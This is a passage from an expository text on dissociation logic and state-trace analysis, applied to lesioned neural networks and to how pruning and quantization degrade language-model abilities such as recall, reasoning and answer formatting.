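No number of single dissociations can rule out a single resource. Dunn, Kalish and Newell (2014), in *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool*, explain that a single dissociation lies on the boundary between two patterns. Suppose an ablation lowers a model's arithmetic score by 30 points and leaves its grammar score at 80. No ordinary test could show whether grammar really fell or rose by a tenth of a point. If it fell, the model got worse at both tasks, which one resource can explain. If it rose, the damaged model is worse than the intact one at arithmetic but better at grammar, which is a crossover.

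State-trace analysis is most useful when there are many small departures from the curve. Twenty pairs of damaged models might each show a crossover too small to be significant, but a test of the whole plot could still reject a single curve.

### The dispute over state-trace analysis

Ashby (2014), in *Is state-trace analysis an appropriate tool*, argued that a state-trace plot alone supports no conclusion about how many parameters or systems produced it. A parameter here is any quantity in a model of the mind that can vary, such as how fast somebody learns. Ashby pointed out that models that vary only one parameter can produce any type of plot, and that single-system and multiple-system models can both produce plots that researchers usually take as evidence for one or the other.

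Dunn and colleagues replied that one-parameter models are so flexible only if performance can get worse as the parameter increases. They consider it a mild assumption that this doesn't happen, because it is part of what it means to measure something. If a higher score on a memory test could equally well mean a weaker memory, we couldn't learn anything about memory from experiments with that test.

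The assumption fails in some cases, as Ashby and Bamber illustrate with a well-known model of how people sort objects into categories. Suppose the objects differ in size and brightness. In one task only size matters, and in the other both properties matter equally. One parameter of the model is the share of attention that goes to size. Raising it from zero to a half improves performance on both tasks. Raising it above a half continues to help on the first task but hurts on the second, because too little attention is left for brightness. A single parameter can therefore produce a reversed association.

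Ashby and Bamber recommend looking for any single curve, including one that rises and then falls. This makes fewer assumptions but needs more data, because researchers who see two separate curves must show that they aren't parts of one curve with the middle missing. The assumption that curves never fall seems more reasonable for damage to language models than for attention, since damage usually makes performance worse. Researchers can check this assumption by varying the amount of damage.

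Dunn and colleagues also listed three reasons why the points might lie on one curve. The conditions may affect only one underlying quantity. They may affect several quantities that contribute to both tasks in the same way, so that performance on the tasks can't distinguish them. They may also change several quantities in a fixed relation to each other, as pruning a model by increasing amounts could easily do.

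By 2022 the two sides agreed more than the titles of their papers suggest. Ashby and Bamber call state-trace analysis arguably the best available way to find out how many parameters vary across tasks. Both sides hold that it can't determine the number of systems, and Dunn and colleagues add that nobody has defined "system" well enough for any statistical method to do so.

Ashby and Bamber proposed defining a single system as one in which any parameter change that affects performance on one task must also affect performance on the other. They then proved that for every plot a single-system model can produce, some multiple-system model can produce it too, and that the reverse is also true unless the plot contains a perfectly horizontal or vertical stretch. But their definition doesn't suit every purpose, because it would exclude the earlier example with Tasks I and II, where losing the first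 half of the one shared resource lowers the score on Task II but leaves the score on Task I at 95.

They compare the problem to counting the processes in the flight of a cannonball. Two numbers are enough to predict how high it goes, how far it travels and how long it stays in the air. Three people could all be right about the physics and still divide the flight into processes differently. One might call it a single process governed by Newton's laws. Another might count two, one that sets the ball's speed and one that sets its direction. A third might also count two, but mean the vertical and horizontal motion.

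Stephens and colleagues found that many published dissociations disappeared under state-trace analysis. Ashby and Bamber object that a single rising curve is compatible with single dissociations, which were all that the leading two-system theory of category learning had predicted in those experiments. They are right that the dissociations were still there, but if a single varying quantity can explain them, they aren't good evidence for two systems.

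### Plotting damage to a language model

Increasing one kind of damage to a language model may change all its abilities together, so an experiment should use at least two kinds. In the invented results below, a researcher disabled increasing numbers of feed-forward neurons in some copies of a model and increasing numbers of attention heads in others.

| Damage | Recall from memory (per cent) | Answering from a passage (per cent) |
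|---|---|---|
| Neurons, light | 75 | 88 |
| Neurons, medium | 55 | 84 |
| Neurons, heavy | 35 | 78 |
| Heads, light | 80 | 76 |
| Heads, medium | 68 | 60 |
| Heads, heavy | 50 | 41 |

Recall and passage scores fall together within each set of three, so either set alone would fit a single rising curve, but the six points together do not. The copy with medium damage to its heads scored 13 points higher on recall than the copy with medium damage to its neurons, but 24 points lower on the passages. This comparison doesn't require the two doses to be equivalent, because a difference in dose alone would make one copy at least as good as the other on both tasks.

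The two groups' scores must overlap on at least one task. If every copy with damaged neurons had beaten every copy with damaged heads on both tasks, one rising curve could have passed through all six points, and the experiment could not have revealed a second resource. The researcher should therefore try a few doses first and choose ones that give the two groups similar scores on one of the tasks.

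It also helps to decide in advance how to treat models that produce only nonsense. Dunn and colleagues describe a category-learning experiment in which the results fitted one curve when the researchers left out volunteers who had learned nothing. Including those volunteers moved the points further from a single curve, but only because the share of non-learners differed between the tasks.

Two separate curves would show that the two kinds of damage differ in more than severity, but the difference might be subtle. Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014), in *State-Trace Analysis*, trained small networks to predict sequences made of two symbols. For some networks, the first and third symbols in each group of three were always the same, and for others they were always different. The researchers then plotted learning of one rule against learning of the other at seven stages of training.

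Yeates and colleagues ran every network at a slow and a fast learning rate, and expected this to change only how soon the networks reached each point on a single curve. A network with one trainable layer behaved that way. But a recurrent network, which feeds its earlier internal activity back in as input, gave a different curve for each rate. It had two trainable layers and the feedback loop, and they think the learning rate changed how much each contributed. Most researchers would still call it one system. Similarly, damage to neurons and damage to heads could produce two curves by disturbing different steps of one computation that both tasks use.

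*A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) comes close to this kind of plot. The study disabled each hidden unit of a small network in turn, tested the network's repetition of real and invented words, and showed each damaged network as a dot. Disabling single units generally caused more errors on invented words, which the paper interprets as a single dissociation. That interpretation compares the two kinds of words within each network, so it doesn't exclude a crossover between networks. If one damaged network made errors on 2 per cent of real words and 30 per cent of invented ones, and another on 10 and 20 per cent, both would be worse at invented words, but the first would make fewer errors than the second on real words and more on invented ones.

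Disabling unit 49 raised the error rate to as much as 80 per cent for both kinds of words. The researchers examined the errors and found that the network was stopping before the end of a word, and that it failed more often on longer words. From the unit's dot alone, a reader might have inferred a severe loss of some shared ability to process words.

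## What a crossover does not prove: evidence from small lesioned networks

If two damaged systems show a crossover, they must differ in more than the amount of one resource, but the two tasks may still use nearly all the same mechanisms. Psychologists and computer scientists have argued this using thought experiments and by damaging small artificial neural networks whose structure they know because they built them.

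### Crossovers from mostly shared machinery

Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines two tasks that use the same mechanism except for one tiny component specific to each. Damage to either component impairs only one task, and the resulting double dissociation can be arbitrarily extreme. Food allergies can produce the same pattern, since one person can eat peanuts but not prawns and another the reverse. Someone who knew no anatomy might infer that people have a separate digestive system for each food, although the same system digests both and the foods differ only in some chemical details.

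A language model could likewise use almost all the same components to recall a fact and to find it in a passage, with only one attention head specific to each task. A researcher who disabled those two heads one at a time would get a perfect crossover, and might wrongly conclude that the model has two large, separate systems.

The components don't even have to be specific to one task. Davies describes a system in which both tasks need two modules, M1 and M2, but Task I relies more on M1 and Task II more on M2. Suppose each answer takes five steps and is right only if all five succeed. Task I takes four steps in M1 and one in M2, while Task II takes one in M1 and four in M2. If each step succeeds 98 per cent of the time in an intact module and 80 per cent of the time in a damaged one, the scores are as follows.

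| System | Task I (per cent) | Task II (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90 | 90 |
| M1 damaged | 40 | 74 |
| M2 damaged | 74 | 40 |
| M1 destroyed | 0 | 0 |

The two partly damaged systems form a crossover, even though both tasks need both modules. The last row shows that the tasks share M1, because completely destroying it ruins both. A researcher who tested only partial damage would miss this.

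Even completely destroying a component may not reveal that two tasks share it. In another of Chater's examples, people normally stand up and use their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone who loses the use of the right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write with it. Someone who loses the use of their legs can write from a chair but can't reach the fruit. Both tasks normally use the legs and the right hand, and the crossover arises only because each task has a different backup. To look for backups in a language model, a researcher could disable the likely substitutes along with the original component and see whether the spared task then fails.

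A double dissociation can appear even when there are no separate parts. Davies quotes an example from Shallice about two patients with blind spots. One sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of vision but not at 15, and the other has the opposite pattern. Yet the cells that handle 9 degrees and 15 degrees belong to one continuous map. Testing the patients at 11 and 13 degrees as well would help reveal this, because on a continuous map the loss should shift gradually with the location of the injury.

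### Items learned first are lost last

These examples show only what could happen. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, studied what does happen in a network that learns its tasks from training data, as a language model does. The network had 10 input units, 10 output units and 100 hidden units between them. Every input and every correct output was a string of ten zeros and ones.

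The network learned two sets of 100 regular items and two sets of 10 irregular ones. For regular items, the correct output was the input with its digits rearranged in the same way for every item in a set. For irregular items, the correct output was random, so the network had to learn each one separately. During training, one regular set and one irregular set appeared 20 times as often as the others.

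Each output unit adds up the signals it receives and converts the total into a value between 0 and 1. Bullinaria counted an output as correct if it was above 0.9 when the target was 1 (a total above 2.2), or below 0.1 when the target was 0 (a total below −2.2). Training kept pushing the totals further past these thresholds even after the answers were right.

Frequent items passed the thresholds sooner because training adjusted the weights for them more often. Regular items had an advantage because an adjustment that helped one usually helped the others. Bullinaria illustrates this with a network that learned to read words aloud. Extra training on "dint" improved its pronunciation of "tint", extra training on "pint" made it worse, and extra training on "comb" had little effect.

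When Bullinaria removed connections from the 100-unit network, the totals drifted back towards zero, and the items that had been closest to the thresholds failed first. If damage shrinks every total in the same proportion, an item with a total of 4 fails once 45 per cent of it is gone, while an item with a total of 8 survives until about 72 per cent is gone. The distance past the threshold therefore works like the answer margin in a language model. In earlier work, Bullinaria and Chater had found much the same order of loss whether they removed hidden units, removed connections, shrank all the weights or added noise to them. Wang and Bagci found that language models lose abilities in a shared order, which might have a similar explanation.

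The damage curves crossed in two of the four sets. With mild damage, the network did better on frequent irregular items than on rare regular ones, and with severe damage the order reversed. This is a resource artifact, as in the earlier example with Tasks I and II. Bullinaria notes that Devlin and colleagues found a similar reversal in 1998 with a network model of how brain damage affects knowledge of living things and objects.

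Researchers can easily mistake an effect of frequency for an effect of regularity. In 1993 Marchman reported that a damaged network trained to produce English past tenses lost regular verbs, such as "walked", more readily than irregular ones, such as "went", which seemed to contradict the finding that regular items are more robust. But Marchman had presented the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often, and Bullinaria obtained the same result by making irregular items more frequent. Comparing facts with grammar in a language model has the same problem, because a grammatical rule applies to a vast number of training sentences, while a fact may appear in only a handful.

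### Why very small networks produce double dissociations

In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Bullinaria and Chater (1993) damaged an even smaller network, with 8 inputs, 16 hidden units and 8 outputs. Its main rule, which covered 224 of the 256 possible inputs, was to copy the input. The exception covered the other 32, whose first four digits were all 0 or all 1. For these, the network had to flip each of the last three digits, so that 00001010 became 00001101.

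| Damage | Errors on the main rule (per cent) | Errors on the exception (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| All weights shrunk | 0.0 | 96.9 |
| One hidden unit removed | 0.9 | 50.0 |
| A different hidden unit removed | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| One connection removed | 0.4 | 50.0 |
| A different connection removed | 41.5 | 0.0 |

The last two rows form a clear crossover, and each results from the loss of only one connection. Bullinaria and Chater tested every possible input, so a lucky choice of test inputs can't explain the crossover. They doubted that it revealed separate mechanisms for the rule and the exception, because a small network can depend heavily on a unit or connection that has no recognisable function by itself.

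Bullinaria explains this by comparing each signal that reaches an output unit with the total. Suppose the total is 5, made up of one signal of 12 and others that add up to −7. Removing the large signal changes the total to −7 and the output from close to 1 to close to 0. If the total came instead from a hundred signals of 0.05, removing one would leave 4.95. In a network with 30 hidden units, many signals were much larger than the total they contributed to, but with 100 hidden units very few were.

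As Bullinaria and Chater made their networks larger, they stopped finding cases in which damage destroyed the rule but spared the exception. Only the single dissociation remained, with regular items more robust than irregular ones. Bullinaria estimates that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units before these artifacts disappear.

Language models are much larger than these networks, but size alone may not prevent the same problem. The 24 parameters that can cripple RoBERTa when disabled, and the handful of super weights in the OLMo models, show that a few components can matter greatly in a large model too. A researcher who gets a crossover by disabling a few components should therefore check how much the model's output depends on each one, whatever the task.

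Large networks can also have the opposite problem, because random damage may fail to reveal parts that really are separate. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network with 100 units for long multiplication, 100 for long division and 200 for everything else. If a researcher removes 40 of the 400 units at random, about 10 will come from each of the two specialised groups. The chance of missing the multiplication units entirely is about 1 in 200,000. The damage would almost always impair both abilities, and the researcher might wrongly infer that they share a mechanism. In the brain, neurons with the same function often lie close together, so a single injury is more likely to affect one group and spare the other.

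Making a network larger does not get rid of every crossover either. In a further simulation with 100 hidden units, Bullinaria trained networks on 200 regular and 20 irregular items and varied how much more often the irregular ones appeared. At a ratio of about 30 to 1, mild damage mostly affected regular items and severe damage mostly affected irregular ones. This happened whether Bullinaria removed hidden units or connections, but the two kinds of damage lowered the two scores at different rates. At certain levels of damage, a network missing hidden units and a network missing connections therefore formed a crossover, even though no part of either served only one kind of item.

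This result may seem contrived because it required a careful balance of frequency, regularity and dose. Bullinaria points out that real languages contain a similar balance, because irregular words that people rarely use tend to die out or become regular. The crossover doesn't contradict the proof that a single resource can't produce one, because removing hidden units and removing connections evidently changed the network in different ways, although neither selectively damaged a mechanism for regular or irregular items.

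Bullinaria and Chater found that retraining a damaged network with few spare units could create, destroy or reverse a dissociation. In networks with plenty of spare units, retraining repaired the damage completely and left no dissociation. This is another reason to test pruned language models before retraining them.

### Plaut's two lesion sites

The best-known double dissociation in an artificial network concerns deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people misread words as others with related meanings, such as "forest" as "tree". One patient, CAV, correctly read 55 per cent of abstract words and 36 per cent of concrete ones, while another, PW, read 13 per cent of abstract words and 67 per cent of concrete ones. The obvious explanation for this crossover is that the brain handles the two kinds of words separately.

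Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, reproduced the opposite deficits in a network with no separate part for either kind of word. The network was one of the models that Plaut and Shallice (1993) had described in *Deep dyslexia*. It had 32 units for a word's letters, 98 for features of its meaning and 61 for its sounds. One layer of 10 hidden units connected letters to meaning, and another connected meaning to sounds. Meaning and sound each also had a layer of 10 "clean-up" units. The clean-up units for meaning received a rough pattern from the meaning units and sent back signals that pushed it towards a meaning the network had learned.

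The network learned 40 words. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, on the assumption that people know more about things they can see and touch. Removing connections between the letters and the first hidden layer mainly impaired abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly impaired concrete words.

The difference in features explains why. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, concrete words had richer meanings, so they benefited more from the feedback connections and depended less on the path from the letters. When that path was damaged, the clean-up units could often still complete a concrete word's meaning from a partial pattern. They helped less with abstract words, whose meanings were sparser. Both kinds of words used both sets of connections, but to different degrees, like the tasks that share M1 and M2.

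Bullinaria accepts these results but thinks the disagreement is mainly about the word "module". Some writers require a module to be innate and closed to information from elsewhere, while others require neither. Plaut's two lesion sites aren't modules in the usual sense, but they contribute differently to the two kinds of words, so one would expect opposite deficits. Bullinaria suggests avoiding the word "module" and describing what each model does.

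Calling the two sites modules can't explain how damage to a single site could produce either deficit. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, report that this also happened in Plaut's network. Damage to each site usually impaired one kind of word more, but some random lesions at the same site had the opposite effect.

Malharin and colleagues then tested a simpler network with no hidden or clean-up units. Its 51 letter units were connected directly to 113 meaning units, which were also connected to each other. They trained ten networks from different random starting weights on 80 words and made ten copies of each network. They then removed between 10 and 80 per cent of either the connections from letter units to meaning units or the connections among the meaning units. For each word, they measured the distance between the network's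 output and the correct meaning.

After damage to the connections from letters, most of the 100 copies of the network did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. After damage to the connections among meaning units, all but a few borderline cases at low levels of damage did worse on concrete words. Training had therefore produced a partial division of labour between the two sets of connections, which nobody had designed.

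Malharin and colleagues describe the mixed results as a double dissociation from damage to one part of the network. By the standards used here, the results show only a within-system double dissociation, because the study compared abstract and concrete words within each copy. The scatter among copies with the same amount of damage may well have included real crossovers, but this comparison can't establish that.

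The network may also be too small in the sense that worried Bullinaria. Its words had at most four letters, so at most four letter units sent signals directly to a meaning unit at a time. Removing one such connection could eliminate a quarter or more of those signals. The average effect of damage at each site is better evidence about the network than the few copies that showed the opposite pattern.

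Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route and a single mechanism, and attributed them to the two tails of a bell curve of performance. For example, suppose a researcher makes 1,000 random lesions of the same size, and the loss on one task minus the loss on the other averages zero with a standard deviation of 8 points. About six lesions will harm the first task by at least 20 points more than the second, and about six will do the reverse.

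These extreme cases can occur without measurement error. If the researcher gave the same damaged models thousands of new questions, the differences would remain, because those particular lesions did have unequal effects. New random lesions in the same place would show that the effects were unusual. Neuropsychologists who study rare patients can't make this check, but researchers who study language models can, and it takes only more computing time.

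### Finding out what a damaged part does

Even a reliable crossover may separate much smaller processes than a researcher has in mind. In the simulation by Yeates and colleagues, for example, changing only the learning rate of a recurrent network gave two curves on a state-trace plot. They compared learning rates of 0.15 and 0.4 in networks with 20 hidden units. A straight line relating learning of the two rules explained 94.6 per cent of the variation, and adding the learning rate as a predictor raised this to 98.1 per cent. In the network with one trainable layer, a single line explained 99.4 per cent, and adding the learning rate made no significant difference.

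This statistical test isn't ideal, since points can depart from a straight line and still lie on one rising curve. Yeates and colleagues also relied on the plot, where the two sets of points seemed clearly separate. They concluded that a group of processes can behave as one process in some experiments and as several in others. If one kind of damage to a language model gives a single curve and another kind gives two, both results may therefore be right.

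A study of a computer chip shows how a true result can suggest a false description. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the processor from an early Atari games console. The processor had 3,510 transistors, and engineers understood it completely. They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

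Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of 1,565 others stopped none. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Some of these were necessary for only one game, so two chips, each missing a transistor necessary for a different game, could form a perfect crossover. The simulated chip has no randomness, so such a crossover would not be due to chance.

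Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to find a *Donkey Kong* transistor in the processor. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any game. The lesions correctly identified transistors that one game needed and another didn't, but they gave no reason to expect the same transistors to matter in a fourth game, or to describe them by the game that failed. Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions might have been more informative if the chip had repeated one mathematical operation instead of running a whole game. Like running a game, answering even a simple benchmark question takes many different operations.

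Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, checked lesion results against what the units of intact networks responded to. They trained 20 networks on Bullinaria and Chater's rule and exception, then removed each of the 16 hidden units in turn. On average, about five removals per network left it better at the rule and about four left it better at the exception. In one network they examined closely, ten units responded to single digits of the input, and three responded to the patterns that called for the exception. Removing the single-digit units generally harmed performance on the rule, and removing the pattern units harmed performance on the exception, so the lesion results matched the units' responses fairly well.

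Lesions gave a less accurate picture of a network that judged logical arguments. Removing one hidden unit caused 192 errors, all on arguments with "if ... then". Removing another also caused 192 errors, all on arguments with "not both ... and". But in the intact network, the unit that seemed to serve only "if ... then" also responded to "not both ... and". The lesions had revealed only the part of its function that the other units couldn't compensate for.

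### Separate parts as the best explanation

Davies argues that no special rule of logic leads from a double dissociation to separate modules. Neuropsychologists reason as other scientists do, by inference to the best explanation. They ask which theory is most probable given all the evidence and which would explain that evidence best if it were true. A double dissociation can shift support from one theory to another without proving either. Counterexamples such as Plaut's network show that the inference can fail, but it is still useful, just as fever helps doctors diagnose an infection even though it occasionally has another cause.

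How strongly a dissociation favours one theory over its rivals depends on what the rivals predict. KF's good long-term memory mattered so much because the leading theory of the time ruled it out. By the same reasoning, Chater points out that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if a whole class of theories can't reproduce it. The patient WB could read 90 per cent of real words but not even the simplest invented ones, which is a serious problem for some network models of reading. It is often hard to judge by thought alone whether a rival can explain a result, so Bullinaria and Chater recommend building the rival model and damaging it.

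Knowing where the damage is can strengthen the case for separate parts. Teuber's definition of a double dissociation required injuries in different places, but cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped this condition because they were studying the mind rather than the brain. Davies argues that the location can still help to decide between theories of the mind. Researchers who damage a language model always know the location. They could make many random lesions in each of two sets of components, keeping the overall damage similar. If lesions in one set nearly always harmed recall more than the use of a passage, and lesions in the other nearly always did the reverse, the tails of a single bell curve could not explain the difference.

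Separate parts would be still more likely if completely removing each set left one task almost intact, even with possible backups disabled. The researcher should also predict results on new tasks. If a set of neurons stores facts, removing it should impair the model's answers to questions about those facts in new wordings and formats, but not its answers to equally fragile questions that don't require the facts. A transistor that seemed specific to *Donkey Kong* would fail this kind of test once someone tried enough other games.

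Two copies of one language model share a structure, but a model trained from a different random start might divide the same work differently. A crossover that recurs at corresponding places in several separately trained models would therefore be better evidence of how models of that kind work than a crossover found in only one, however large the difference in scores.

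## Pruning and quantization: which claimed orders of loss survive correction

Researchers who compress language models disagree about which abilities fail first. Jin and colleagues found that pruned models lost facts before they lost the ability to use a supplied passage. Wang and Bagci list other studies, some of which suggest the opposite order. Jaiswal and colleagues (2024), like Jin and colleagues, found that pruning harms recall first. But von Rad and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of compression and found that models kept their knowledge but got worse at reasoning and following instructions. Wu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven compression methods and found that they harmed knowledge about popular people and things more than knowledge about obscure ones.

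These findings don't strictly contradict each other, because the studies damaged the models in different ways and used different tasks and scoring rules. The tasks that seemed fragile usually required the model to write an exact answer, while those that seemed robust were usually multiple choice.

### Controls in the fact-recall experiments

Jin and colleagues compared recall with several ways of using the prompt. In one test, a passage in the prompt gave a made-up answer that contradicted the real one, so a model could not succeed by remembering the fact. Average accuracy stayed within 5 per cent of the intact models' level until 70 per cent of the weights were gone. In other tests, the models saw 32 lists of numbers, each labelled according to a hidden rule, and had to label a new list. Depending on the rule, this ability survived the loss of 60 or 70 per cent of the weights.

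The main results came from pruning four models with SparseGPT. The order of loss was the same with Wanda and with two models from another family, although the limits were lower. It also appeared in undamaged smaller models trained from scratch. Replacing a 30-billion-weight model with a 13-billion-weight one lowered recall by more than 5 per cent, whereas a 6.7-billion-weight model could still use a passage about as well as the largest model.

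To check whether labelling number lists was too easy to fail, Jin and colleagues lengthened the lists from four numbers to eight. The models then tolerated even more pruning, up to 80 per cent. But the pass rule measures loss relative to the intact model's score, so making a task harder can make it look more robust. Guessing between two labels scores 50 per cent, so if an intact model scores 52 per cent, a pruned model that only guesses has lost less than 4 per cent of that score and still passes. With lists of 16 numbers, the intact models were so close to guessing that Jin and colleagues drew no conclusion.

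The comparison between questions with and without a passage is more convincing. In both cases the model wrote out an answer that had to match the reference exactly, so neither lucky guesses nor a difference in format explains the result. But the tasks were not matched on answer margin, and the correct answer may well have a larger lead over the alternatives when the passage contains it.

Jin and colleagues suggest that the number of weights a model needs for facts grows with the number of facts, while a small set of weights may be enough to learn from examples in the prompt. The two abilities would then have different performance/resource curves, and that difference alone would be enough to produce a resource artifact.

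### Larger losses on harder mathematics

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested models trained to write out long solutions before answering. In one setting, they used 4 bits for the weights, the numbers passed between layers and the stored results that attention reuses. A model with 32 billion weights lost 4.17 points on the competition problems of AIME-120, 1.40 points on MATH-500, which mixes easy and hard problems, and none on the school problems of GSM8K. Liu and colleagues concluded that quantization does more harm on harder tasks.

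Those three figures are weak evidence by themselves. AIME-120 has only 120 problems, so a drop of 4.17 points is a net loss of five problems. One 8-bit method lowered the same model's AIME score by 3.34 points while slightly raising its average over five benchmarks. The 4-bit setting also lowered the model's score by 6.06 points on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam, but did not lower its score on a programming test. After correction for guessing, the model lost 15 per cent of its score on the science exam and 7 per cent on AIME.

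Smaller models give a clearer picture. The table shows percentages correct before and after 4-bit quantization by the same method.

| Model size (billion weights) | AIME-120 | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 21.7 → 10.0 | 84.4 → 64.8 | 84.6 → 78.6 |
| 7 | 45.0 → 25.0 | 94.6 → 82.8 | 91.4 → 90.8 |
| 32 | 61.7 → 57.5 | 96.4 → 95.0 | 94.4 → 94.4 |

The smallest model lost more points on MATH-500 than on AIME because it had few AIME points to lose. As a share of its intact score, it lost 54 per cent on AIME, 23 per cent on MATH-500 and 7 per cent on GSM8K, which is the same order as in the larger models.

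Before quantization, the two larger models scored higher on MATH-500 than on GSM8K, but quantization lowered their MATH-500 scores more. Accuracy before quantization therefore doesn't explain which of these two scores drops more. Liu and colleagues also compared the five difficulty levels within MATH-500, which share a format and a scoring rule. After quantization, a 14-billion-parameter model scored about the same overall but lost more than 2 per cent on the hardest level.

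Models seem to fail on harder mathematics first. But we would expect this order even if all the tasks drew on a single resource, just as a damaged reading system would fail on rare words before common ones.

One apparent crossover in the same study depends on scores near chance. Liu and colleagues used GPTQ to make two 3-bit copies of the smallest model, guiding the rounding with mathematical text in one and Wikipedia text in the other. The copy made with mathematical text scored 71.6 per cent on MATH-500, against 49.4 for the other, but 23.7 per cent on the science exam, against 27.3. Both science scores are close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so the difference between them is probably luck.

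### A single strength for all tasks

Wang and Bagci tried to separate the effects of the damage, the task and the answer format. They applied seven kinds of damage, four random and three used in practice, to eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The 16 tasks, each with 300 questions, included adding numbers, naming capital cities, finding a code in a list, copying a nonsense word and answering questions from nine benchmarks.

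The models answered in four formats: multiple choice, the bare answer, the answer inside a JSON template, and the answer written twice, separated by a comma. Before running each test, Wang and Bagci preregistered their main predictions and what would count as success.

They described each model's decline under each kind of damage with the formula

*c*(*d*) ≈ exp(−*n* × *h*(*d*)).

Here *c*(*d*) is the chance-corrected score at dose *d*, scaled so that the intact model scores 1. The damage strength *h*(*d*) varies with dose but is the same for every task, while each task has a fixed fragility *n*. If capitals have a fragility of 1 and exam questions a fragility of 3, damage of strength 0.2 leaves 82 per cent of the score on capitals and 55 per cent on the exam. Damage of strength 0.5 leaves 61 and 22 per cent.

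This is a one-resource model, in which damage of higher strength leaves less of the resource. If the formula is exact, no crossover can occur. Suppose damaged copy A beats copy B on one task. Because fragility is always positive, the damage to A must have the lower strength, so A must beat B on every other task too. When A and B have different kinds of damage, this argument holds only if each task has the same fragility under both.

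The formula is stricter than the general idea of a single resource, which allows any curve that never falls as the resource increases. A poor fit would therefore not have ruled out a single resource.

The formula fitted fairly well. It explained 87 to 95 per cent of the variance in the logarithms of the scores for noise, random zeroing and neuron ablation, 74 to 88 per cent for random layer removal, and 70 to 93 per cent for the three compression methods. When Wang and Bagci gave each task a single fragility for all seven kinds of damage, the formula still explained 72 to 82 per cent, compared with 84 to 91 per cent for separate fits. Some of that gap comes from the extra freedom of the separate fits, but some may reflect real differences between kinds of damage.

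### How closely the orders agree

Wang and Bagci then averaged out the effect of format and compared the order in which tasks failed. Within a model, the task fragilities under two kinds of random damage had a median correlation of 0.90. Pruning and quantization use sample text to choose what to remove or adjust, but the fragilities under these methods still had a median correlation of 0.875 with the same model's fragilities under random damage.

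A few extreme tasks can produce a high correlation even if the rest are in no particular order. Without the three most robust tasks and the most fragile one, the correlation fell to 0.73. This is still well above what chance would typically produce, since 95 per cent of the correlations were below 0.18 when Wang and Bagci shuffled the task labels at random.

If the tasks draw on a single resource, a damaged model's scores on some of them should also predict its scores on the others. Wang and Bagci measured how fragile each task was under random damage, then used four tasks to estimate how strongly each compressed model had been damaged and predicted its accuracy on the other twelve. The typical error was 11 to 12 percentage points, compared with 20 to 21 points when they assumed that every ability shrank by the same proportion.

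The predictions missed the preregistered target of 10 points. That target may have been too strict, since two random draws of the same damage at the same dose typically differed by about 12 points on the same test. Fragilities measured in other model families predicted losses almost as well as the model's own. So once the overall strength of the damage is known, a model's loss on a short-answer task depends mostly on the task and the format.

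### Margins, templates and rare answers

In every model, tasks on which the intact model had smaller answer margins failed earlier, and the margin accounted for a median of 63 per cent of the differences in task fragility. The intact model's accuracy was a worse predictor in six of seven models. When Wang and Bagci removed the effect of the margin, the correlation between different models' task orders fell from 0.95 to 0.68, whereas removing the effect of accuracy lowered it only to 0.92.

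They also derived how fragility should depend on the margin. Suppose that a task's typical margin is μ and that damage adds a random amount of typical size σ to each margin. Whether the task's answers survive then depends only on μ/σ. The formula above requires the logarithm of the remaining score to be a fragility multiplied by a strength. Only a power of μ/σ splits into two such factors, so fragility must be proportional to μ^(−β) for some β.

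If the strength of the damage grows with the variance of the random amounts, β equals 2, and halving the margin makes a task four times as fragile. The median estimate of β across the eight models was 1.95, but individual estimates ranged from 0.74 to 3.07. The same mechanism may explain why Bullinaria's small networks lost the items closest to their thresholds first.

The margins also help with the dispute over whether factual recall fails first. Capitals of well-known countries had some of the largest margins and were among the last things the models lost. Knowledge questions from MMLU had middling margins and failed earlier than the average task. Recall therefore does not always fail first, and Jin and colleagues' questions may have had smaller margins than questions about capitals.

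Answer format made an even larger difference than the task. Under random damage, a task was typically 1.5 times as fragile when the model wrote a bare answer as when it chose between options. It was 2.5 times as fragile when the model answered in JSON, and 8 times as fragile when it had to write the answer twice. By the formula, damage that leaves 90 per cent of the score for choosing between options would leave about 43 per cent for writing the answer twice on the same questions.

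Most of that extra fragility comes from the template. At intermediate damage, 83 per cent of the errors in the format that required two copies were breaks in the template, and most of those outputs still contained the correct answer. Writing remained more fragile than choosing when Wang and Bagci ignored the template and scored only the content. In another check, which assumed that guessing earned nothing on any written answer, the difference appeared in five of eight models, fewer than the seven they had required.

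Within a task, rare answers failed before common ones. Wang and Bagci looked only at facts the intact model knew and counted how often the answers appeared in a large public collection of training text. For capitals, they counted texts that mentioned both the country and its capital. Facts with higher counts survived more damage, with a median correlation of 0.42, and the correlation was similar for science questions. For codes the model only had to find in the prompt, the correlation was 0.08.

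This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that compression spares obscure knowledge, but they grouped questions by how popular the subject was, not how common the answer was. A question about an obscure village can have "France" as its answer. In Wang and Bagci's data, the frequency of the capital predicted survival when they held the frequency of the country constant, but not vice versa.

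Wu and colleagues also included questions that the intact model might have answered correctly without knowing the fact. Damaged models tend to fall back on common answers, which are sometimes right. Wang and Bagci did not reanalyse Wu and colleagues' data, so this explanation is plausible but untested. Whether or not it is correct, losing rare answers first does not suggest that a model stores rare and common facts separately.

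### Published rankings after correction

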